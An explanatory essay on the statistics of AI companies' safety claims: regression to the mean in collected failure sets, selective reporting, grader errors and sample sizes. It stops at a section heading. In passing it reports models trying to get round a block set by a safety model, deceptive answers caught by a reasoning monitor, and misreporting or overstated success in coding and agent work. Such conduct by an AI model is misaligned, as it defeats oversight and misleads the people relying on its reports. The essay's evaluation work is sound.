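OpenAI built its main set of safety tests around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". This is a sensible way to find what needs fixing, because randomly chosen prompts produce few failures. But it can make the next model look better than it is.

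The problem arises partly because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model always fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and has a 5% chance of failing each of the other 950. In one run we expect 50 + 47.5 = 97.5 failures. If the company makes a new test from the failed prompts and runs the same model on it, we expect the model to fail the 50 hard prompts again but only 5% of the other 47.5, or about 2.4. Failures fall from 97.5 to 52.4, or by 46%, even though the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

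If p is the probability that the model fails a given prompt, then in general:

share of collected prompts that fail again = sum of p² ÷ sum of p

In the example, this is 52.4 ÷ 97.5, or 54%. If the model always failed some prompts and never failed the rest, the share would be 100% and there would be no false improvement. If it failed each of the 1,000 prompts 5% of the time, the share would be 5%, and an unchanged model would appear to have eliminated 95% of its errors.

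The company can remove this effect by rerunning the old model alongside the new one. But the collected prompts still overrepresent the old model's weaknesses, so a new model that is equally good overall but always fails a different set of 50 prompts would look better on them.

| Model and prompts | Number of prompts | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, all prompts | 1,000 | 97.5 | 9.75% |
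| New model, all prompts | 1,000 | 97.5 | 9.75% |
| Old model again, its collected failures | 97.5 | 52.4 | 54% |
| New model, the old model's collected failures | 97.5 | 7.3 | 7% |

On the collected prompts, the new model makes 86% fewer errors than the old one, even when the old one is run on them again. If the company had collected the new model's failures instead, the old model would have appeared to make 86% fewer errors. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, which would make the bias smaller, but the test result alone is not enough to determine how much smaller.

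The remedy is to get new answers from both models on prompts chosen without regard to how either model had answered them, such as a random sample of real conversations. If failures are too rare in that sample, the company can select prompts by subject, for example by taking every question about drug doses. Once the new model has been in use for a while, the company can also collect its failures and run the old model on them. If each model does much better on the other's failures than on its own, the errors have at least partly moved to different prompts.

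OpenAI acknowledges this bias in one part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It tested Astra against prompts that attackers had designed to get past earlier models, and notes that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore "expected". The same reasoning applies to conversations in which users caught earlier models making mistakes.

Old failures are still good for checking a repair. If the new model keeps failing the same prompts, the repair has not worked.

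### What OpenAI's factuality claims rest on

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model, which became the default in May, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. GPT-5.3 Instant was the right comparison because it was the previous default and there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. As in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took its figures for earlier models from their latest versions, which suggests that it retested GPT-5.3 Instant. If so, regression to the mean does not explain the improvement.

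The choice of prompts could still explain part of the 37.3%. OpenAI says the flagged conversations came from users of "our prior models" but does not specify which ones. If many came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the test contained an unusual number of prompts that model handles badly. The comparison was probably fairer if they came from much older models. OpenAI could address this by reporting the improvement separately for conversations from each earlier model.

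The 52.5% figure is less exposed to this bias because OpenAI describes those prompts by subject and difficulty. But OpenAI does not explain how it judged difficulty, and if it chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, the figure has the same bias.

OpenAI's primary set of prompts represents ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content. It is the closest of the three sets to ordinary use, so its result matters most for judging whether ChatGPT now invents fewer facts. The announcement has no figure for it. OpenAI reports in the card that the model improved on all three sets, "particularly on high stakes domains", so the improvement on the primary set was probably smaller than 52.5%.

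"Fewer hallucinated claims" could mean either a smaller number of false claims or a smaller share of claims that are false. The announcement describes the new model's answers as "tighter", so they may contain fewer claims overall. On HealthBench, however, its answers were about 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, so its answers to high-stakes questions may not have been shorter.

Neither the announcement nor the text of the card gives the number of factuality prompts or a margin of error. Another result in the card suggests that some of OpenAI's test sets are small. On hateful content, the share of unacceptable responses rose from 9.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 17.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference when it compared the models prompt by prompt. With one answer per prompt and the usual 5% significance threshold, that is possible only if the set had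 fewer than about 200 prompts. If the factuality sets are similarly small, the true reductions could differ noticeably from the reported 52.5% and 37.3%.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI again used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the specific error the user had flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol" but gives no percentage in the text.

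How often a model repeats the flagged error is the measure most susceptible to selection bias, since each conversation is in the test only because an earlier model made that exact mistake. A new model can avoid that mistake and make a different one. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Astra improved on both measures, which is better evidence of improvement. Its advantage was largest at very low reasoning settings, and OpenAI said in August that the lowest settings account for the vast majority of ChatGPT usage.

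It is also unclear which version of Sol OpenAI compared with Astra. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an updated Sol, while the July version stayed in Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) describes the August version as tuned for shorter answers and better factual reliability. A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, defines "GPT-5.6 Sol" in that announcement as the version in Codex and the API, the service for software developers. The card's section on hallucinations does not specify a version. If OpenAI used the July version there too, ChatGPT users who had the August version probably gained less from Astra than the test suggests.

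News reports can easily attach the wrong number to this claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The launch announcement lists those figures under alignment, not factual accuracy. They probably come from a test of false statements about the model's own abilities. OpenAI describes such a test in the announcement and says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make these statements, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If they do come from that test, the figures don't measure how often Astra invents a court case or a drug dose.

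OpenAI used flagged conversations again in October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Progress on another failure, false reports about finished work, has been less steady. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra in a test designed to encourage such misrepresentation. But according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models that followed in November were more likely than the earlier Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

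### Training aimed at the test

A developer can lower the error rate on a test by training the model on its prompts, or on close imitations of them, without making the model much more reliable elsewhere. Choosing among versions by their test scores also inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck. If five versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra have a similar bias, since each is the best score across reasoning settings. The bias partly cancels if the older model's figures are also its best scores across settings.

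The usual protection is to test on material not used in training. In each fixed test of resistance to attack, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that had not generated any of Astra's training data. It also built some tests after Astra's training had finished, so the training could not have targeted them. In one of these, a second model blocked an action as unsafe, and the tested model could give up, find a safer alternative or try to get round the block. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of attempts and Astra never did. However, a model may behave better simply because it recognises that it is being tested.

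OpenAI does not say in its section on hallucinations whether it trained Astra on flagged conversations like those in the test. Such conversations would be natural training material because they show where earlier models went wrong. Training on them could also reduce errors in real use, but probably by less than on the test.

### Changed graders and settings

OpenAI warns in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For example, longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI changed the grading to deduct points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and add points for shorter ones.

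| HealthBench | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 2,904 | 4,222 |
| Score before length adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| Score after length adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.1 is slightly better than GPT-5 without the adjustment but clearly worse with it. Astra is slightly ahead of GPT-5 when both scores are adjusted, but comparing GPT-5's unadjusted score of 63.1 with Astra's adjusted score of 58.3 would make Astra's answers look worse.

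Companies also make mistakes when they run tests. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the tests. The corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, while the launch announcement has 63.4, apparently the uncorrected figure. Sol's score is 60.5 in both, so the mistake had reduced the new model's lead from 4.2 points to 2.9.

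The "hallucination rate" in Astra's launch announcement changed twice in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first pair of figures and 79% lower in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is a small error for a score of 90% but enough to halve a failure rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card does not give the number of items in this test.

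The software around a model can affect its test score more than the model itself does. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. Reasoning settings can also have a large effect. For a time, OpenAI's page listed Sol's score on a cybersecurity test as 11.5% instead of 5.5%. The company later explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

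### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test set stays the same even when the product's users change. If the grader and settings also stay the same, any difference in scores between two models comes from the models or from chance. This makes it possible to detect changes too small to notice in conversation.

In October 2025, OpenAI ran SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on the August and October versions of GPT-5. The hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. If OpenAI used all 4,326 questions in the published set, the three-point rise in the hallucination rate is probably not due to chance. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so the 49% rate is of little use for predicting errors in ordinary conversations. But the comparison is useful evidence that the October version was no better at answering such questions from memory, and probably slightly worse.

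People outside the company can also run a public test. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result in 2023 because the questions were public and both versions of GPT-4 were still available. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its flagged conversations, which are private. OpenAI also planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it, and in the meantime only paying users could select the older model in ChatGPT. Anyone who may later want to check a claimed improvement should therefore run their own prompts through the current model several times and save the answers, so that one grader can assess them alongside the next model's.

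## Judging figures companies publish from live use

A company can avoid unrepresentative test prompts by measuring failures in real user conversations. The result should be closer to what people experience than a score on hard prompts, but outsiders can't check it because the conversations are private. They have to judge it by what the company discloses about its method.

### Three measurements in one announcement

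OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that unsatisfactory responses had become 65% to 80% less common in live traffic. It also gives results from automated tests on difficult conversations and from clinicians who rated responses.

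| Fall in unsatisfactory responses | Live traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with the August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

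OpenAI chose the conversations in the automated test because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 73% is therefore the error rate on those conversations, not the share of all real conversations about psychosis or mania that ChatGPT mishandled in August. Even the live figure for severe symptoms covers only "challenging conversations", and OpenAI does not explain which ones qualified.

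The live figures count responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies", which are OpenAI's internal guides to good and bad responses. That could include both failing to refer someone to a crisis line and endorsing a delusion, and OpenAI doesn't break the figures down by severity. OpenAI also used the guides to train the model, so the model may have improved more by OpenAI's standard than by someone else's.

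The announcement also estimates how often certain kinds of conversation occur, and these small percentages are easy to mistake for failure rates. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. For psychosis or mania the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, and for emotional attachment 0.15% and 0.03%. OpenAI does not give the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly, before or after the update, so the rate before the 65% reduction is unknown.

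OpenAI also omits the number of live conversations, the exact dates and the margin of error. It acknowledges that the conversations it is looking for are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly. To find enough of the unsafe ones, its detector has to flag some harmless ones too, which ChatGPT probably handles well. If the detector flagged more harmless conversations in October than in August, the failure rate would fall with no change in the model. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same detector for both periods.

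The clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI measured in live traffic, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. They rated different conversations, and they disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of responses (agreement ranged from 71% to 77%). Such disagreement tends to make a real improvement look smaller. It is also possible that the August GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had, in which case part of the 65% improvement would only return performance to GPT-4o's level. OpenAI did not compare those two models in its announcement.

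### Flattery in a live experiment

Comparing a failure's rate in August with its rate in October can mislead because the users or their problems may change in between. An A/B test avoids this by giving two versions of a product to different users during the same period, normally at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests in which flattery was 69% less common with the standard GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The tests used the most recent GPT-4o, not the flattering version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

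On a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. Here the results on difficult prompts and in live traffic agree fairly well.

OpenAI describes the live measurement as preliminary and based on a random sample of responses. It does not give the sample size, a margin of error, the starting rate or a definition of flattery precise enough for others to apply. The difference between free and paying users could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also used a flattery score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If it used the same scoring method on live traffic, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that method detects.

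### A live rate that stops before the new model

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has much more detail about its sample. The company took 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was flattering in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the flattering ones.

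Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic's staff checked a few grades by hand, using conversations users had agreed to share, but the post doesn't include an error rate for the grader.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. This result comes from a stress test, so it doesn't show that the live rate fell from 25% to about 12%. Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered them. It gave part of each conversation to the new model as if the new model had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder for the model to change course.

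Like OpenAI's flagged conversations, this test overrepresents the weaknesses of earlier models, which puts Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage if many of the conversations were its own. Anthropic had also studied how users' objections led Claude into flattery and built training scenarios from those patterns, so the new models had been trained on similar material. The results do include confidence intervals, and flattery fell on other subjects as well as relationships. They are good evidence that Opus 4.7 resists this kind of pressure better. To find out how much less often users now encounter flattery, Anthropic would have to repeat the March and April measurement with the same grader after most people had switched to the new model.

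### A failure that seemed to become more common

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows whether the user was harmed. Of the 1.5 million consumer conversations they studied from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion.

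The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, published their definitions, their confidence intervals and the instructions for their grader, Claude Opus 4.5. They report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a generous standard, because a grader that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

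Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not track disempowerment potential in general traffic over a year. They instead used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation.

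The people who give ratings, and their reasons for giving them, could still have changed. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 500 are potentially disempowering and 4,000 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 8,000 and the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Sharma and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the possibility that users had become more willing to discuss their vulnerabilities. They also note that the increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it.

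A company can also overstate bad news. Anthropic says near the top of its summary of the study that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing, but explains only much later that the trend comes from rated conversations. It also mentions that flattery, the most common way in which Claude risked distorting beliefs, has been declining across generations of Claude. Both trends could be real, because a new model might flatter less in response to any given message while more people bring it the personal questions that invite flattery. The model would then have improved even though its users met the failure more often.

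### What companies choose to publish

Companies have commercial and legal reasons to prefer good results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that AI companies have responded to lawsuits over harm to chatbot users by suggesting that they are trying to curb the behaviour. Even accurate figures can give a false impression if a company chooses which measures to publish. Suppose it tracks ten failure modes whose true rates haven't changed, and chance gives each measured change a standard deviation of 15%. If the errors are independent, the largest measured fall will average about 23%.

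A company can also choose which dates to compare. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour fluctuate a good deal within the life of one model, so a company with weekly figures could often find two weeks that show a decline.

In November 2025 xAI updated its chatbot Grok. *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's announcement, reported "significant reductions in hallucination rate" on real questions from users. VentureBeat gives the rates as 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast and 4.22% for Grok 4.1, a fall of 65%. Both models had web search and answered without extended reasoning. xAI defines the rate as the percentage of claims in a response that contain an error, averaged over responses. It does not say how many questions it used, who or what graded the responses, or what the margin of error is.

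xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, contains two less welcome results that are missing from the announcement. In a test where users suggest a wrong answer, the flattery rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, but 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. In a test of lying under pressure, the rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without. With 1,000 questions, the rise to 0.49 is probably not due to chance, while the rise to 0.46 could be. In the accompanying text, xAI explains that training against flattery reduces it, and does not remark that the rate was higher than Grok 4's. The announcement links to the card, so xAI did not hide these results. But someone who read only the announcement would learn that Grok had become more accurate and not that it had become more inclined to agree with users' mistakes.

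Measurements can also change between reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described a test of harmful requests in six languages and reported that Grok 4 answered less than 0.5% of them. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the earlier results came from the English prompts alone. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered about 7% of the requests with reasoning and about 5% without. Grok 4.1 may be no more willing than Grok 4 to answer harmful requests, and xAI warns against comparing the old and new figures.

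Companies' figures are still worth considering, because only the companies hold the conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* says that little is clear about how chatbots behave at scale beyond a few public reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also publish results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic publicised the apparent rise in disempowerment. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 card that the standard model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and reported in its GPT-5.5 card that the model appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor on prompts representative of ChatGPT use.

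OpenAI suspected that the last result was partly an error, because removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a developer who has not had time to investigate a flaw in a test has to assume the worst. He is right that an unexplained increase should count as an increase for now. But good results need the same scrutiny. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on hateful content to a flaw in the test, but a company has less reason to look for a mistake behind a good score. If companies mostly look for errors in their bad results, the published record will be too favourable even when every correction is right.

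### Seven questions for a published figure

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5's reasoning version deceives less often than o3, the model it replaced, holds up well. A monitor read the reasoning that the models write before they answer, and flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 as deceptive and about 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version. The table compares this claim, from the GPT-5 system card, with the claim about self-harm and suicide from OpenAI's October announcement.

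| Question | Deception: from 4.8% to 2.1% | Self-harm and suicide: down 65% |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | An answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions | A response that falls short of OpenAI's internal guides, at any severity |
| What were the two rates, and out of what? | 4.8% and 2.1% of responses | Not given |
| What did the company compare, and what else changed? | o3 and its successor, using the same monitor | The August and October versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI also added other safeguards |
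| Do the conversations represent ordinary use? | Yes, though the new model was a near-final version | Apparently, within this subject |
| How many conversations were there, and what is the margin of error? | "A large set", with no margin of error | Not given |
| How often is the grader wrong? | 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive responses, in a separate internal dataset | Not given for live traffic |
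| Did any related measure get worse? | Yes, GPT-5 more often decided not to cite sources when told to | Not stated |

The deception figure could still mislead if GPT-5's written reasoning revealed less than o3's, because the monitor would then miss more deception. Results that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026 make this less likely. On average across its tests, monitors could infer more from GPT-5's reasoning than from o3's.

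The self-harm figure may be just as accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI can use it to estimate how many people still get a bad response or how much of the fall could be chance. If OpenAI also published the failure rates for August and October and the number of conversations it graded, outsiders could make much better estimates of both.

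## Counting rare failures: sample sizes and grader errors

Anyone with access to a company's logs can estimate the failure rate in two periods and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance. They draw a random sample of exposures from each period, say 100,000 responses, have the same grader label every response, and compare the two failure rates. Real graders make mistakes, but we first assume that this one doesn't, to keep the arithmetic simple.

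### The margin of error

Suppose the samples contain 20 failures before a repair and 10 after it. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% interval of 12.2 to 30.9 for the count of 20 and 4.8 to 18.4 for the count of 10. A binomial interval is more accurate for common failures, but the two hardly differ when failures are rare.

To judge the fall itself, the analyst needs an interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one:

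95% interval = ratio × exp[± 1.96 × √(1/failures before + 1/failures after)]

The ratio here is 0.5, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.07, so the data are consistent with anything from a 77% fall in the failure rate to a 7% rise. An exact calculation also shows that the evidence is weak. If the repair did nothing, each of the 30 failures was equally likely to occur in either sample, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. With samples twice as large and counts of 40 and 20, the interval would run from 0.29 to 0.86, which excludes 1, the ratio for no change.

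The formula breaks down when one sample has no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n responses is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The rule of three therefore uses 3 ÷ n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in 10,000 responses, that bound is about 30 per 100,000. A system that fails 20 times per 100,000 responses would show no failures in a sample of that size about 14% of the time.

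In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, extra training to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The original and retrained versions each typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so that sample was too small to show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

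### How many exposures it takes

Power is the chance that a study will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a good approximation for rare failures is:

exposures in each period = 7.85 × (rate before + rate after) ÷ (rate before − rate after)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

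| Rate before | Rate after | Exposures needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,400 |
| 20 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 | 235,000 |
| 20 per 100,000 | 16 per 100,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 2.4 million |

In each of the three rows where the rate halves, the analyst expects about 47 failures before and 24 after. The precision depends on the number of failures, and the analyst checks the millions of other responses only to find those failures.

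These figures assume that failures are independent, but failures across several turns from one user are not. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request may get the same failure five times. If 20 failures came from 20 people, the standard error of the count is √20, or about 4.5. If they came from four people with five failures each, it is √(4 × 5²) = 10. The analyst would then need about five times as many responses for the same precision.

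The bootstrap is one way to allow for this. A computer draws users at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Sampling one response per user would remove the dependence, but it would change what the ratio measures, because a person with 500 conversations would count as much as a person with one.

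### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader's recall is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose a failure occurs 50 times per 100,000 responses, the grader has 80% recall and 99.9% specificity, and a repair halves the failure rate.

| Per 100,000 responses | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 50 | 25 | −50% |
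| True failures flagged | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 | none |
| All flags | 140 | 120 | −14% |

A company that counted flags would report a 14% improvement when the real one was 50%. Counting flags can also overstate progress. If the new model's style halved the false alarms, flags would drop from 140 to 90, a 36% fall, even though the failure rate hadn't changed.

The table follows from an identity:

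share flagged = recall × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With 140 flags per 100,000, the correction gives (0.0014 − 0.001) ÷ 0.799, which recovers the 50 failures per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to model graders.

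Grader errors can matter for fairly common failures too, such as the deception that OpenAI's monitor flagged in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. If the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses, as reported, and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, an invented figure, the true rates would be 4.6% and 1.3%. Deception would then have fallen by 71%, rather than the 56% calculated from the flagged rates.

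When failures are rare, false alarms are the most damaging grader error. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses model graders to estimate the share of views that goes to rule-breaking content. They calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references were invented, only 4% of the ones GPT-5.1 flagged as invented would be.

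Low recall is also common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that reported success on tasks they had not completed. When each method flagged 10% of the agents' attempts, the best model grader caught 13% of the false reports, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. A small detector trained for the purpose caught 72%.

A grader's overall accuracy can hide either problem, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns. A grader that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate on the responses in the table.

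A correction formula can't reveal failures if the grader flags nothing, because the corrected failure rate will be zero or negative whatever the grader's recall. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although a person confirmed 23 defects in them. The model grader had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the programmers had made the check depend only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A company relying on such a check could sincerely report no failures.

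### Measuring the grader's errors

To estimate recall and specificity, people label some outputs that the grader has also labelled. The estimates are themselves uncertain, and the interval for the failure rate has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues and Dobi and colleagues both use this approximation:

variance of corrected rate = [variance of share flagged + (1 − rate)² × variance of specificity + rate² × variance of recall] ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)²

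Suppose the grader checks 100,000 responses, and people have labelled 10,000 acceptable responses and 100 failures to measure its error rates. The corrected failure rate is then 50 per 100,000, plus or minus 83, which is too imprecise to be useful. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of the grader's specificity, because the 10,000 acceptable responses produce only about ten false alarms.

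Having people read the flagged responses takes much less work. They would confirm about 40 of the 140 flags per 100,000 responses. Dividing 40 by the grader's recall of 80% gives an estimate of 50 failures again, now with an interval of about 36 to 69. If the grader catches the same share of failures in both periods, halving the failures also halves the confirmed flags, and recall cancels out of the ratio between the periods.

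Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the failures the grader missed. Only 10 of the 99,860 unflagged responses in the example are failures, so someone reading them at random would find about one in 10,000. Analysts therefore need failures from elsewhere, such as user complaints or a second grader that flags far more responses. If those failures are easier for the grader to catch than typical ones, the recall estimate will be too high.

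People miss failures as well. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

If developers adjust a grader's instructions after reading its disagreements with people, they also need newly labeled outputs to measure its accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against reusing the original outputs. The grader will agree with people more often on those outputs than on new ones.

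Analysts can also use a bootstrap to include uncertainty about the grader's errors in the final interval. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to label 3,850 passages from British police logs, and people reviewed 250 of them. The researchers resampled those 250 passages 10,000 times. Each time, they recalculated how often reviewers changed each of the model's labels and applied random changes at those rates across all the passages. This lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, with an interval from 19.4% to 26.7%. An ordinary sampling interval around the raw 29.4% would have missed most of the error.

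### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction starts from the grader's flags and adjusts them. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise:

failure rate = human failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the full sample − flag rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 responses chosen at random from 50,000 and find failures in 10%. The grader flagged 12% of those 1,000 but only 11% of all 50,000, so the labelled sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set. The correction subtracts λ times this one-point difference from the human estimate, which gives 9% when λ is 1. The PPI++ version of the method chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the grader is useless, λ will be close to zero and the human estimate will barely change.

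When the grader has labelled far more outputs than people have, the variance of the estimated failure rate falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between grader and human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 1,670 would without the grader. Below about 0.2, the grader probably doesn't help. For a failure that occurs 50 times per 100,000 responses, the grader with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity reaches only 0.23. A random sample of 1,000 responses would also have only about a 40% chance of containing such a failure. The method works best for failures common enough that people find dozens of them in a random sample.

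Researchers disagree about which correction is safer. According to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed that PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was more precise than Rogan-Gladen, especially with a poor grader. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-labelled outputs differ from the traffic, whereas Rogan-Gladen remains valid if the grader's recall and specificity are the same in both.

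That condition is easy to violate when comparing two models. In one of Fiedler's tests, applying a single set of error estimates to both models made the more accurate one look significantly worse. Labelling a random sample of each model's own traffic avoids both problems, so the extra labels are usually worth collecting to support a claim that failures have declined.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a stated limit, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid when analysts check the results repeatedly.

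### Oversampling risky cases

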